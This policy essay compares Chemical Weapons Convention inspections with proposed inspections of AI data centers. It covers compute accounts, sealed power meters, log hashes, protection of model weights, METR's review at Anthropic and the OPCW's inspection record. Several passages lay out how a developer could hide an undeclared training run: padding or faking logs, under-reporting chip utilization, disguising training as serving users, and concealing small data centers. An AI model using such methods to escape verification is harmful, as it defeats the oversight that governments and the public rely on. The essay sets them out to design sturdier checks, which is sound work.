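| Repair log | Listing working chips as broken | Power readings, orders for spare parts |
| Power readings | Replaying old data or bypassing the meter | Sealed meters, the power company's bill, a search for hidden cables |

Exaggeration may be the hardest of these to catch, because the company hides secret work by overstating legitimate work. It might report one experiment twice, or submit code padded with pointless calculations that it never ran. Inspectors can search for duplicates fairly easily. Baker and colleagues consider padded code harder to detect, since someone has to work out which calculations a program needed.

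Companies could also evade an inspection by deleting the evidence, so an agreement would have to require them to keep it. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing users' data for a month would add only about 0.01% to the cost of processing it. Users' privacy would be a more serious objection than the cost.

### A compute account for 90 days

Suppose inspectors ask the site with 100,000 chips to account for the previous 90 days. The logs and invoices might give these figures.

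| Use | Chip-hours |
| --- | --- |
| Declared run of 10²⁶ FLOP | 69 million |
| Smaller training runs and experiments | 40 million |
| Running finished models for users | 80 million |
| Idle or under repair | 17 million |
| **Total explained** | **206 million** |
| Unexplained | 10 million |
| **Available (100,000 chips × 24 hours × 90 days)** | **216 million** |

The missing 10 million chip-hours are 4.6% of the total, equal to all 100,000 chips running for 100 hours. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40% of capacity, the missing hours come to 10⁷ × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴, or about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is enough for a training run above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

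The gap doesn't prove that anyone did such a run, because the company may have lost the logs for some failed jobs or forgotten to record a maintenance shutdown. In a chemical plant, the inspectors could measure the tanks, but nobody can store a chip-hour. A compute account therefore has no closing stock to measure, and inspectors need readings taken at the time. If working chips draw one kilowatt and idle ones 0.3, the site would have used about 197 gigawatt-hours with the missing chips idle and 204 with them training. Meters on the individual servers could show which was more likely, and on which days.

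Baker and colleagues would handle ambiguous findings in stages. Inspectors would first ask for an explanation, then look more closely at the servers or staff involved, then seek more intrusive access. In an extreme case, they could demand that the company switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation. An agreement could also borrow the OPCW's "uncertainty" label for chip-hours that remained unexplained.

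### How accurate the account must be

A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours at this site. That is 3.2% of the 90-day total, so a 90-day account can expose such a run only if its errors are smaller than that. The limit would be 0.8% for a yearly account and almost 10% for a monthly one. Frequent accounts therefore make a quick run much easier to spot, but a developer could still spread the work over a year and use less than 1% of the chip-hours each month. To catch this, inspectors should carry unexplained hours forward instead of starting each account at zero.

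Larger sites need more accurate accounts. At a site with a million chips, the same run would be only 0.3% of the 90-day total, and ordinary variation can be bigger than that. Baker and colleagues note that the speed of Meta's Llama 3 training varied by 1–2% with the time of day.

The 206 million chip-hours that have been explained could hide more undeclared work than the 10 million that are unaccounted for. The declared run takes 69 million chip-hours at 40% of capacity but only 56 million at 50%. A company that reached 50% and reported 40% would have almost 14 million chip-hours for undeclared work, and its account would still add up. If inspectors assumed that every company runs its chips as efficiently as possible and treated the rest as unexplained, an honest company with inefficient code would look guilty.

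The chip-hours needed to serve users are even harder to estimate, because chips can run at anywhere from below 1% to about 90% of capacity, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. Suppose all 80 million chip-hours went to serving a model with 500 billion weights, at two operations per weight per token and 10% of capacity. Users would have received about 29 trillion tokens. At 12% of capacity, the same tokens would take only 67 million chip-hours, leaving enough for a secret training run of 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Customers' bills would be correct in both cases, so inspectors would have to measure how fast the model runs on those chips or recognize training from its power pattern.

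### Five days' notice

Five days' notice is long enough for this site to complete a Tier 3 run. The staff could also use the time to delete a secret model and write logs for jobs that never happened. A chemical company gets the same five days, but scrubbing every pipe and waste tank is much harder than deleting files.

An AI inspectorate could remove most of this advantage by having operators send it a hash of each day's job log that night. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of the file. The inspectorate would learn nothing about the jobs from the code, but during a visit it could check that the logs were the originals. A false entry written on the day itself would still have a valid hash, so inspectors would also need readings from sealed power meters to compare with the logs.

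Neither measure would stop an operator from loading undeclared servers onto a truck. The chip count would work better with 24 hours' notice, as at a Schedule 1 facility, than with five days. The records review could follow later in the week, once the company had found the right staff and documents.

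## Protecting trade secrets and model weights

Inspectors ask for access to staff and documents that hold a company's secrets. The CWC's negotiators expected chemical firms to worry about this, so they wrote an Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information, usually called the Confidentiality Annex.

### How the OPCW protects a chemical company

The Annex allows the OPCW to ask only for the minimum information it needs. Information is confidential if a government marks it so, and the Director-General can also classify other material as confidential if its release might do damage. Confidential information is classed as Restricted, Protected or Highly Protected. In Britain, the plant has to agree to the level given to the inspectors' report, and *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* recommends using the same level as for the site's declaration. OPCW staff may see commercially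 sensitive information only if their work requires it.

For some sites, the OPCW and the host government also sign a facility agreement. It settles in advance which areas inspectors can enter, which records they can read, how they take samples, what instruments they use and how the site stores confidential papers between visits. Schedule 1 facilities must have an agreement. Schedule 2 sites have one unless both sides agree to skip it. Sites in the lighter tiers have one only if their government asks.

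Most records stay at the plant. The company lends the inspectors a lockable room, which they lock and seal whenever they leave it, including overnight. Before the inspectors leave the country, British officials check that their hard drives are blank and that they are taking no documents without the plant's full consent.

A company can also hide things unrelated to the inspection, a practice the guide calls managed access. It can cover equipment, log off computers or limit how many inspectors enter a sensitive room. It can also offer "random selective access", in which the inspectors pick one building or filing cabinet out of many and the company edits unrelated secrets out of the documents. The guide tells companies to use managed access sparingly, because routine use looks suspicious and the company still has to show that it complies.

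The chemical analysis is also designed to protect trade secrets. The inspectors' instrument separates a sample into its components and breaks each one into charged fragments, whose pattern identifies the chemical. Normally it would show everything in the sample, including any secret additive. In its "blinded" mode, the software compares each pattern with a library of chemicals relevant to the CWC and displays only the matches. If there are none, the inspectors learn only that the software found nothing from the library. The method can't find an agent that is missing from the library. A harmless chemical whose pattern resembles one in the library can also cause a false match, and the company may have to reveal more about the sample to resolve it.

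OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. The Director-General must investigate an alleged breach and can waive a staff member's immunity so that a court can hear the case. In Britain, unauthorized disclosure of information obtained under the Chemical Weapons Act is a crime. But under the Annex, the OPCW isn't liable for breaches by its staff. A Confidentiality Commission appointed by the Conference handles disputes between governments and the OPCW over breaches, but a company has to persuade its government to bring the case.

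The Commission appears never to have had a dispute to settle, and there appears to be no public record of a routine inspection causing a serious leak of a chemical company's secrets. This is encouraging, but a firm that found a competitor using its process might never learn whether an inspector, an employee or a hacker was responsible. The OPCW has also had security problems outside routine inspections. In 2018, the Netherlands expelled four Russian intelligence officers who had parked a car full of hacking equipment next to its headquarters. In 2019, internal documents about a suspected chemical attack in Syria became public, and the OPCW later found that two former inspectors had breached confidentiality.

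### What an AI company would want to hide

An AI company has at least six kinds of secret, and inspectors need different ones for different aims.

| Secret | To check the amount of compute | To rule out a prohibited training run | To check safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model weights | Not needed | Saved versions, used in a closed facility | Use of the running model, without a copy |
| Training methods | Number format and utilization | Code for the parts that inspectors repeat | Not needed |
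| Training data | Not needed | Data for the same parts | Not needed |
| Customers' workloads | Names and chip-hours of major customers | Power patterns, and logs if those look odd | A sample of requests and answers |
| Chip layout | Where each server is | Links between servers | Not needed |
| Security arrangements | Not needed | Not needed | Only if the agreement has rules on guarding weights |

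Checking the amount of compute is the least intrusive of these aims, but companies may still object to it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information among the things the company considers too commercially sensitive to publish. A compute account consists of this information, so inspectors would need to see the exact figures on site and report only whether they matched the declaration, as CWC inspectors do for a Schedule 3 plant that declares a range.

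Customers' workloads raise a different problem, because the secrets belong to customers who may not know about the inspection. A cloud provider could include an inspection clause in its contracts, but a hospital or a bank would reasonably want assurance that inspectors could see how many chip-hours it used but not its files.

### Stolen recipes and stolen weights

Someone who steals a chemical process still has to build a plant, buy the ingredients and find people who can run it. The theft usually hurts only the firm that developed the process.

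Someone who steals a model's weights has the whole product. A model with 500 billion weights takes up about one terabyte and fits on a drive smaller than a phone. Sixteen H100s have enough memory to run it. Renting them at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $770 a day, whereas the owner might have spent $139 million on a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

The weights may also be dangerous once a thief has removed the safeguards, and most victims of a cyberattack or weapon developed using the model would have no connection with the company that lost the weights. The CWC's protections are therefore not enough for weights. Secrecy agreements, criminal penalties and the Commission discourage leaks or deal with them afterward, and American law can compensate a company for its loss, but nobody can recall a copied model. An agreement would have to arrange inspections so that even a dishonest inspector could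 not take the weights.

Protecting model weights during an inspection is more feasible than it sounds, because the files are very large and inspectors never need a copy. A measuring device limited to sending out one kilobyte a day would need about 2.7 million years to leak a terabyte.

Training methods are harder to protect from inspectors. A technique that took a team months to find may take a few sentences to explain, and an inspector who has read the code can't forget it. In this respect, they are much more like a chemical recipe, except that a competitor with enough chips could use them almost at once. The CWC's five years of secrecy would probably outlast the value of most such techniques, if former inspectors kept their promises.

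Inspections could also put weights at risk indirectly. A monitoring device from a foreign supplier might contain a hidden transmitter, and a plan showing every server and cable would help a burglar. The inspectorate's own computers would be a target too. METR (2026), the nonprofit that measures AI time horizons, disclosed two attacks on itself this year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes neither group obtained anything sensitive but considered both incidents near-misses. An inspectorate with files on every large developer would attract more capable attackers, so it should keep as little data as possible, mostly totals and hashes.

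### Answers without the underlying data

An AI counterpart to the blinded chemical analysis would take in secret data and output only an agreed answer. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on something similar for nuclear weapons, whose designs neither country would reveal. A detector in a closed box would measure the plutonium and light a green or red lamp. The weapon's owner had to be sure that the box didn't record the weapon's design, and the inspectors had to be sure that the lamp wouldn't turn green regardless of what the box measured. One solution is to build several identical boxes and let the inspectors choose at random which one to use and which to take apart. No country put the system into routine use.

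A sealed power meter is the simplest equivalent for AI. It could analyze its readings internally and send out only the day's electricity use and whether the pattern looked like training. The raw readings should stay inside, because a competitor might use them to work out when a developer was training and on what scale. Power meters are ordinary equipment, but in 2025 Baker and colleagues listed suitable sensors and tamper-proof server enclosures among the things engineers still had to develop or identify.

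Confidential computing goes further by encrypting data even while a processor works on it. The processor also signs a statement of which program it has loaded. An evaluator could load secret test questions, the company could load its weights, and only the score would come out. Some versions are already common in AI chips, and the UK AI Security Institute's pilot with Anthropic showed that such tests are possible. But chipmakers sell the feature mainly to protect customers from hackers. In an inspection, the company under suspicion may have the chip in its own building and plenty of time to tamper with it. That is much harder to defend against, and Baker and colleagues already considered the feature probably breakable.

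To check what a training run really did, inspectors could repeat part of it in a closed facility that both sides guard:

1. During the run, the developer saves the model at regular intervals and sends the inspectorate a hash of each saved version.
2. Afterward, the inspectors pick some intervals at random.
3. The developer loads the code, the data and the saved versions for those intervals into the facility, which checks them against the hashes.
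4. The facility's chips repeat the training from one saved version to the next and report only whether the results match.
5. Both sides watch while staff wipe or destroy the memory.

Suppose a developer divided a run of 10²⁶ FLOP into 10,000 intervals and faked a tenth of them to hide 7 million chip-hours of other work, enough for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Repeating ten intervals chosen at random would have a 65% chance of catching at least one fake, and repeating 30 would have a 96% chance. Repeating 30 would take 1,000 H100s about nine days. The developer would also have to store 10,000 versions of the model, at a terabyte or more each.

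An honest developer could fail this test, because chips that work in parallel can add numbers in a different order each time, which changes how the results are rounded. The facility would have to allow for small differences without letting a developer use that allowance to hide cheating. A dishonest developer might still pass by submitting faked code or data. As of 2025, nobody had built a facility that two rival governments would both trust.

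Cryptography could eventually remove the need for a guarded building, at least for finished models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system that lets a company commit to one model and then prove that this model produced a given answer. Anthropic suggests such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. An inspector could use one to confirm that customers were getting the model that evaluators had tested. A proof wouldn't show how the model was trained, whether its safeguards work or what the other chips in the building were running.

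Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, put FlashProve's overhead at 70–95 times. If that is the extra chip time, proving every answer at the site with 100,000 chips would be impossible. The site spent 80 million chip-hours on users in 90 days, and the proofs would need at least 5.6 billion, 26 times what all its chips could supply in that time. Proving one answer in 10,000, chosen by the inspectors, would add less than 1% to the chip time spent on users. That is workable even with the prototype, provided that the company can't tell in advance which answers the inspectors will choose.

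### METR inside Anthropic

This year's most detailed outside look at an AI developer relied on trusted people rather than on any of these methods. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the company gave them equipment and workspace. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half people working for eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free in the analysis.

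METR's access at Anthropic went far beyond what an OPCW team gets at a chemical plant. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it received, which includes measurements from different stages of training, the compute used in each area, internal models' scores and forecasts for a future model. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the rate were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times the earlier one. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

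Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. METR wrote that the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers. The redacted material includes key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. This is the kind of knowledge about methods that an inspector could remember after leaving the building.

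Readers can still check part of the argument. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, METR found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. The public evidence is therefore compatible with a much smaller acceleration, and readers can't see why METR settled on a factor of two. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that its private case is stronger, which may well be right, but outsiders can't confirm it.

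Access did reveal something the public couldn't have found. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reported that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. The company thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a speed-up of more than 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public report's wording was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to 2.

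METR's access still depended on Anthropic's goodwill. Before METR had reached a conclusion, the company canceled a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable. The check was the part of the assessment closest to a compute account. If a chemical company withheld the records for a material balance, OPCW inspectors would report an "uncertainty", and the company's government would have to answer for it. METR could only disclose the cancellation, and it acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in the future if it criticized redactions. It also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a role at Anthropic and turned down an offer.

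A British House of Commons committee has since tried to see the missing evidence. On 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give it the unredacted report, while accepting that this made METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the material, but did not justify withholding it from a committee that would treat it as confidential. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

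Byrne has the better argument. The OPCW doesn't publish its reports on individual plants either, but the inspected company doesn't decide which government officials may read them. An AI agreement could let a few cleared experts from several member countries see everything the inspectors saw, on the company's premises if necessary, and say publicly whether the evidence supports the findings. It should at least include a right like METR's to disclose that a company has redacted something and whether the conclusions depend on the redacted material.

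Secrecy would also do less damage if inspectors answered narrower questions. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on the opaque judgment of people with access, and that AI companies don't yet make standardized claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. Estimating how much AI speeds up research takes judgment, so without seeing the evidence, readers have little more than METR's reputation to rely on. Checking whether a site can explain 99% of its chip-hours is much closer to what OPCW inspectors do, and an inspectorate could publish the percentage a site explained without revealing how anyone trains a model.

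## What routine inspections have found and missed

By the end of August 2025, OPCW inspectors had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference. Later figures show a total just above 5,000 by March 2026. No public OPCW report appears to describe a routine industry inspection that exposed a weapons program. Inspectors have mostly found mistakes in declarations.

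### Mistakes in declarations

The OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2017* (2018) breaks down that year's results by category. Inspectors recorded an "issue requiring further attention", such as an undeclared plant or a badly wrong figure, in 23 of 241 industry inspections.

| Category | Inspections in 2017 | With an issue requiring further attention | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
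| Schedule 1 | 11 | 1 | 9% |
| Schedule 2 | 42 | 11 | 26% |
| Schedule 3 | 19 | 3 | 16% |
| OCPF | 169 | 8 | 5% |
| All | 241 | 23 | 10% |

Schedule 2 declarations contain more figures that could be wrong, and teams spend about twice as many working days inspecting a Schedule 2 plant as an OCPF. Inspectors also made 152 lesser observations that year, typically about declarations. Nine visits were to plants that turned out not to be subject to inspection.

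By the OPCW's count, only 11 of 200 inspections in 2024 led to an issue requiring further attention, and none ended in an "uncertainty", the most serious label. Governments may have become better at filling in the forms, but inspectors may also be noticing less because they spend less time at each plant. The average OCPF inspection took 8.3 inspector-days in 2024, down from 11.1 in 2017.

Few of these results rest on chemical tests. Inspectors took samples during six industry inspections in 2024, and during about 130 of the 5,000 since 1997. The negotiators had expected regular sampling. Manley, who worked at the OPCW, explained in 2002 that the equipment weighed 300–500 kilograms, which made it expensive to fly, and that companies thought a full analysis would reveal too much.

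### Syria's undeclared weapons

Syria joined the CWC in October 2013, less than two months after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus. By January 2016, the OPCW had verified the destruction of everything Syria had declared, including more than 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents. Nine months later, a Syrian air force helicopter dropped at least one gas cylinder on the town of Kafr Zeita and injured 35 people, according to an OPCW investigation published in January 2026.

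The OPCW had doubted Syria's declaration from early on. In 2014, it set up a team to question Syrian officials, visit former weapons sites and take samples. Syria then amended its declaration 20 times, adding a production plant, four research facilities, work on six more chemical agents and many munitions. By the end of 2024, the team had raised 26 issues and resolved only seven.

Inspectors began to get much better access after President Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) reported that the old government had deliberately left important parts of its program undeclared. More than 100 locations may have been involved, and inspectors had visited 20 by March 2026, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

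The search has been difficult even with a cooperative government. In January 2026, a team went to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders, but learned on arrival that they were gone. Syrian officials later told the team that the cylinders had been taken to a scrapyard a month earlier.

In May 2026, more than 12 years after Syria joined the treaty, inspectors found undeclared chemical munitions there, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta. Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) quoted the UN's disarmament chief calling it a "momentous discovery". The OPCW disclosed the find in a monthly update on 26 May, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026).

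Regular inspections came closest to a find at a Syrian government research center in Barzah. In 2018, inspectors there detected a Schedule 2 chemical from a family that includes nerve-agent precursors, and six years later Syria still hadn't explained it to their satisfaction. These inspections were separate from the routine industry ones. The Executive Council had specially ordered them twice a year, with access to every room in every building.

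### Novichoks and epibatidine

In September 2017, the OPCW verified the destruction of the last of Russia's declared chemical weapons. Russia had declared agents including sarin, soman and VX, but no Novichok. Less than six months later, attackers used a Novichok in Salisbury. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, but Russia denies involvement.

Routine inspections had little chance of finding the source because, as Bertha points out, they follow declarations, and Novichoks weren't yet on a Schedule. Even now, a government that wanted to hide a small laboratory could leave it out of its declaration.

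In a more recent case, five European governments concluded in February 2026 that someone had poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who died in prison in 2024, with epibatidine. This toxin can come from a frog, but chemists have also made it in laboratories since the 1990s while looking for new painkillers. Fernando Arias, the OPCW's Director-General at the time, described it as more toxic than VX and confirmed that using it to kill is a chemical weapons violation. As with the Novichoks, the amount needed for a murder is far too small to require a declaration.

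As far as the public evidence shows, inspectors missed Syria's weapons and Novichoks because the rules directed them to other sites, not because they overlooked these weapons at commercial plants they had visited. The OPCW also doesn't regularly inspect stocks of riot control agents, mainly tear gas, which 137 countries had declared by the end of 2024. Its laboratories have since confirmed tear gas in samples from the battlefield in Ukraine, where its use as a method of warfare is illegal.

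### Deterrence or looking in the wrong place

When the OPCW reached its 3,000th industry inspection, it announced that the inspections had confirmed compliance at those sites, but made no claim about other sites (OPCW 2015). Manley had already called the verification system a "resounding success" after its first five years. On this view, 5,000 visits with no weapons found is what we should expect if inspections deter cheating, because a government can't safely make nerve agents in a pesticide factory that inspectors may visit next week.

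Critics can explain the same record without crediting deterrence. A government that wants secret weapons would probably make them at a military site, and the owner of a declared resin factory never had a reason to help. Bertha thinks routine inspections work much as the negotiators intended, but sees their dependence on declarations as an important weakness. Arias warned in 2025 that new technology lets people develop and produce toxic chemicals without OPCW verification. China's foreign ministry has called for reform of the industry inspection system.

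The two sides agree that weapons programs avoid declared plants but disagree about whether inspectors are the reason. The deterrence view has some historical support, because governments used civilian cover before the CWC. In the 1980s, Iraq ran its chemical weapons program under the name of a state pesticide company, and Libya described its weapons plant at Rabta as a pharmaceutical factory. But both were weapons projects with a civilian label, so they are weaker evidence about ordinary companies.

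Syria's archives could provide better evidence. In January 2026, the new authorities gave the OPCW 34 boxes containing more than 50,000 pages, which its experts are analyzing. If the papers show that officials considered using commercial factories and decided against it because of inspections, the deterrence view would be much stronger. If officials never considered doing so, the critics would have a good case, at least for Syria.

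Evidence is also missing on how often inspectors would notice a violation in front of them. Suppose the 5,000 inspections were a random sample and inspectors noticed every violation. If more than 0.06% of plants had been breaking the treaty, or about three of the 5,072 sites open to inspection at the end of 2024, inspectors would have had at least a 95% chance of catching one. If they noticed only one violation in ten, that threshold would rise to 0.6%, or about 30 sites. The real inspections weren't a random sample and took place over almost three decades, so these figures are only a rough guide.

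The OPCW could measure the detection rate with blind tests, such as having a volunteer factory plant signs of nerve-agent work to see whether an ordinary inspection team notices. It already tests laboratories before trusting them with samples. It also runs exercises, including one in Britain in 2017 with a mock clandestine laboratory, but a team on an exercise knows there is something to find.

Until somebody does such tests, the record is decent evidence that few declared plants make chemical weapons, but it is almost no help in estimating how many countries have them.

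### The inspection nobody requests

By October 2025, more than 28 years after the CWC took effect, no country had requested a challenge inspection, the treaty's remedy for undeclared sites. None did so even after Syria repeatedly used chemical weapons while a member.

Bertha argues that each year without a challenge inspection makes the first one harder to request. The first inspection would attract enormous attention, and an inconclusive result could discredit the whole procedure. A government also has to name a place to inspect, and after Salisbury, knowing that a Novichok existed was not enough to identify which Russian building to search.

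In Syria, governments set up special missions instead. Syria agreed to one that investigated whether attacks had taken place. This avoided a formal accusation but made the inspectors more dependent on Syria. After the 2018 attack on Douma, the inspectors waited almost a week to enter the town. A separate UN and OPCW body had the power to name the attackers, but Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017 after the body blamed Syria for a sarin attack.

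In 2025, Benin, Chad and Mauritania asked the Executive Council to seek answers from Sudan about alleged chemical attacks. In March 2026, Arias told the Council that the OPCW's Secretariat had no authority to act on its own initiative in such cases.

This also lowers the value of routine inspections. They can push a weapons program out of existing factories and into a secret site, which makes cheating more expensive because a government has to build, supply and staff the site without anyone noticing. But if no government will ask for an inspection of the secret site, that extra expense may be the only deterrent left.

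### What visits to declared data centers would show

An AI inspectorate would face the same problem. Routine visits could show whether a declared data center had the chips on its inventory and could account for their use, but they couldn't show that the country had no undeclared data centers. For that, inspectors would need the whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence that Baker and colleagues propose, with satellite images as a less robust supplement.

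Clean results would need careful interpretation too. Suppose inspectors visited 100 of 300 declared sites at random in a year and found no violations. Even if they could detect every violation at the sites they visited, as many as seven of the 300 sites could still be breaking the rules. If they missed half of the violations at those sites, the number could be as high as 16. Both figures use the same 95% standard as the chemical example.

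Blind tests would be easier to run for AI than for chemicals, because hiding a computing job doesn't involve handling toxic substances. A volunteer company with 1,000 chips could secretly use 3% of its chip-hours over 90 days for a training run and disguise the run in its logs. At $2 per chip-hour, this would cost about $130,000. An inspectorate should run such tests before its first real visit and publish how many of the hidden jobs its teams found.

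### Hiding a data center

A large data center is much harder to hide than a chemical weapons laboratory. A rocket can sit in a bunker for 12 years without electricity, but chips need power to run. A site with 100,000 chips needs a 120-megawatt connection, enough for roughly 100,000 American homes, and releases nearly all that energy as heat. At $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost $3 billion. Somebody also has to make them, deliver them and replace the ones that break.

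A government could still hide a dangerous amount of computing. Satellites start to miss sites at about 10 megawatts, and a site that size could do a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days or one of 10²⁶ FLOP in less than ten months. A larger cluster could go inside a disused aluminum smelter, which may already have a power connection of several hundred megawatts. Satellite images might show new cooling equipment on the roof, but not what it was cooling.

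The advantage also disappears once training ends, because the 16 H100s needed to run a large model would fit in an ordinary office. Inspectors would therefore have to find the site during training. A large training run can be over in a month, but in Syria the OPCW had serious doubts in 2014 and did not find the rockets until 2026.

An AI agreement should go further than the automatic challenges that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose and make visits to undeclared sites routine. Each year, the inspectorate could list every building that appeared to use more than 10 megawatts without a clear explanation. If the list had 200 buildings and owners could explain 180 of them with electricity contracts and photographs, ten visits a year would cover half of the remaining 20. In the United States, choosing sites by a fixed rule might also make it easier to use administrative warrants instead of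 criminal ones.

Governments would probably refuse to let inspectors into some military bases, which are among the most likely places for a secret project. Inspectors could instead ask to measure the power flowing through the lines outside the fence. There could be many innocent explanations for a base drawing 15 megawatts, but far fewer for one drawing 120.

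## Whether AI companies would accept inspection

Governments control access to military bases, but companies own most of the world's AI chips. These companies could lobby against a treaty, fight inspections in court, or help to write rules they can accept, as the chemical industry did for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### Why chemical companies supported the treaty

Some American chemical companies that had made weapons in the First World War lobbied the Senate to reject the Geneva Protocol, which the United States did not ratify until 1975. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the industry came to favor disarmament because of the Vietnam War, when public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange showed that military work could ruin a company's reputation.

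In 1978 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned most US chemical production capacity, began to support a worldwide ban on chemical weapons. Its members no longer made these weapons, so they had no sales to lose. A treaty might be adopted even without their support, and they wanted to influence its terms. They also expected good publicity for supporting the ban and very bad publicity for opposing it.

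In 1989, diplomats met representatives of about 95% of the world's chemical production at a conference in Canberra. An industry group then met regularly with the negotiators in Geneva and helped design the plant inspections. It won protection for trade secrets and limits on how intrusive the inspections could be. Companies preferred routine inspections to challenge inspections, because a challenge would suggest that they had broken the treaty.

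By 1993, governments had tested the procedures in more than 200 practice inspections. The first three in the United States took place at commercial plants, including a thiodiglycol plant in Baltimore and a herbicide plant in Louisiana. Companies could therefore see what inspectors would ask for while negotiators could still change the rules.

When the Senate debated ratification in 1997, the association lobbied for the treaty against conservatives who called it a burden on business. It warned that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the country stayed out, because the treaty restricts trade with countries that haven't joined. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention: Potential Effects on U.S. Industry* (1997), the law firm Pillsbury Madison & Sutro told clients that the most troublesome parts were intrusive inspections by foreigners and the possible loss of secrets.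 It considered the cost of compliance less serious.

### What inspections cost

The first American practice inspection cost the company $10,000 and took about 100 hours of staff time. Industry representatives doubted that it was a good guide, because real inspections would involve foreigners and different procedures. The Defense Department estimated costs of $200,000 to $500,000 for large, complex sites with secret military work, which would have to train escorts, cover equipment and rehearse. The Office of Technology Assessment thought these figures might be too high, partly because companies would pay some of the costs only once.

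There appears to be no public tally of what companies have spent on inspections. But the inspections turned out smaller than the Office of Technology Assessment expected, with two to four inspectors instead of six to ten, and few teams take samples. If a visit costs a company about as much as the first practice inspection, perhaps $26,000 in today's money, a plant inspected once every 29 years spends an average of about $900 a year. The yearly paperwork probably costs many plants as much, and it is a bigger burden for small firms.

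Inspecting data centers would cost far more than inspecting chemical plants, but still little compared with a data center's revenue. If 20 employees spent four weeks on each visit, at $300 an hour, each visit would cost the company just under $1 million. Two visits a year to a site with 100,000 chips would cost about 0.1% of the $1.75 billion a year that the chips could earn at $2 per chip-hour. Switching off the chips would cost $4.8 million a day, so companies would probably care more about whether inspectors could interrupt a training run than about staff time.

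### Why drug companies resisted

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. In the 1990s its members began negotiating a protocol to add declarations and visits. *The CWC Verification Regime* (Perry Robinson, 1998) describes a draft that covered vaccine makers and some other plants that grow microbes. The draft provided for infrequent visits that did not require an accusation.

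The American drug makers' association had supported the CWC, but it opposed routine visits under the proposed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention and would accept only investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol, arguing that it would put national security and confidential business information at risk, and the negotiations collapsed.

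When the industry complained about a new kind of burden, Perry Robinson answered that the CWC already applied to drug and biotechnology companies. That answer is only partly convincing, because an OPCW inspector looks for listed chemicals and has little reason to examine a company's microbes. Perry Robinson also pointed out that the Soviet Union had built capacity for making biological weapons inside its civilian drug industry, which is a good argument for visiting drug plants.

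Those microbes were a large part of the difference. A drug company may have spent years developing the strain that makes its product, and a thief who takes a few cells can grow more. In this respect a strain is more like model weights than a chemical recipe. Inspectors would also have struggled to clear an innocent company, because vaccine makers have good reasons to grow dangerous organisms, whereas a detergent factory has no good reason to have sarin. An inspection could therefore have exposed a drug company's secrets and damaged its reputation without establishing whether it had done anything wrong.

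They also had less to gain. They had no damage to their reputation like that from Agent Orange to repair, and staying out of the protocol did not threaten their exports as staying out of the CWC threatened the chemical industry's. Their opposition may not have been decisive, however. The Bush administration also doubted that the protocol would detect violations and wanted to protect its own biodefense work, so it might have rejected the protocol even if the companies had supported it.

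### How AI companies compare

| | Chemical companies in the 1990s | AI developers | Cloud providers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American firms affected | About 4,000 | Perhaps 15 | A few giants and many smaller firms |
| Main secrets | Production processes | Model weights and training methods | Customers' data and workloads |
| Trade exposure | Large exports | Foreign-made chips, customers worldwide | Foreign-made chips, data centers abroad |
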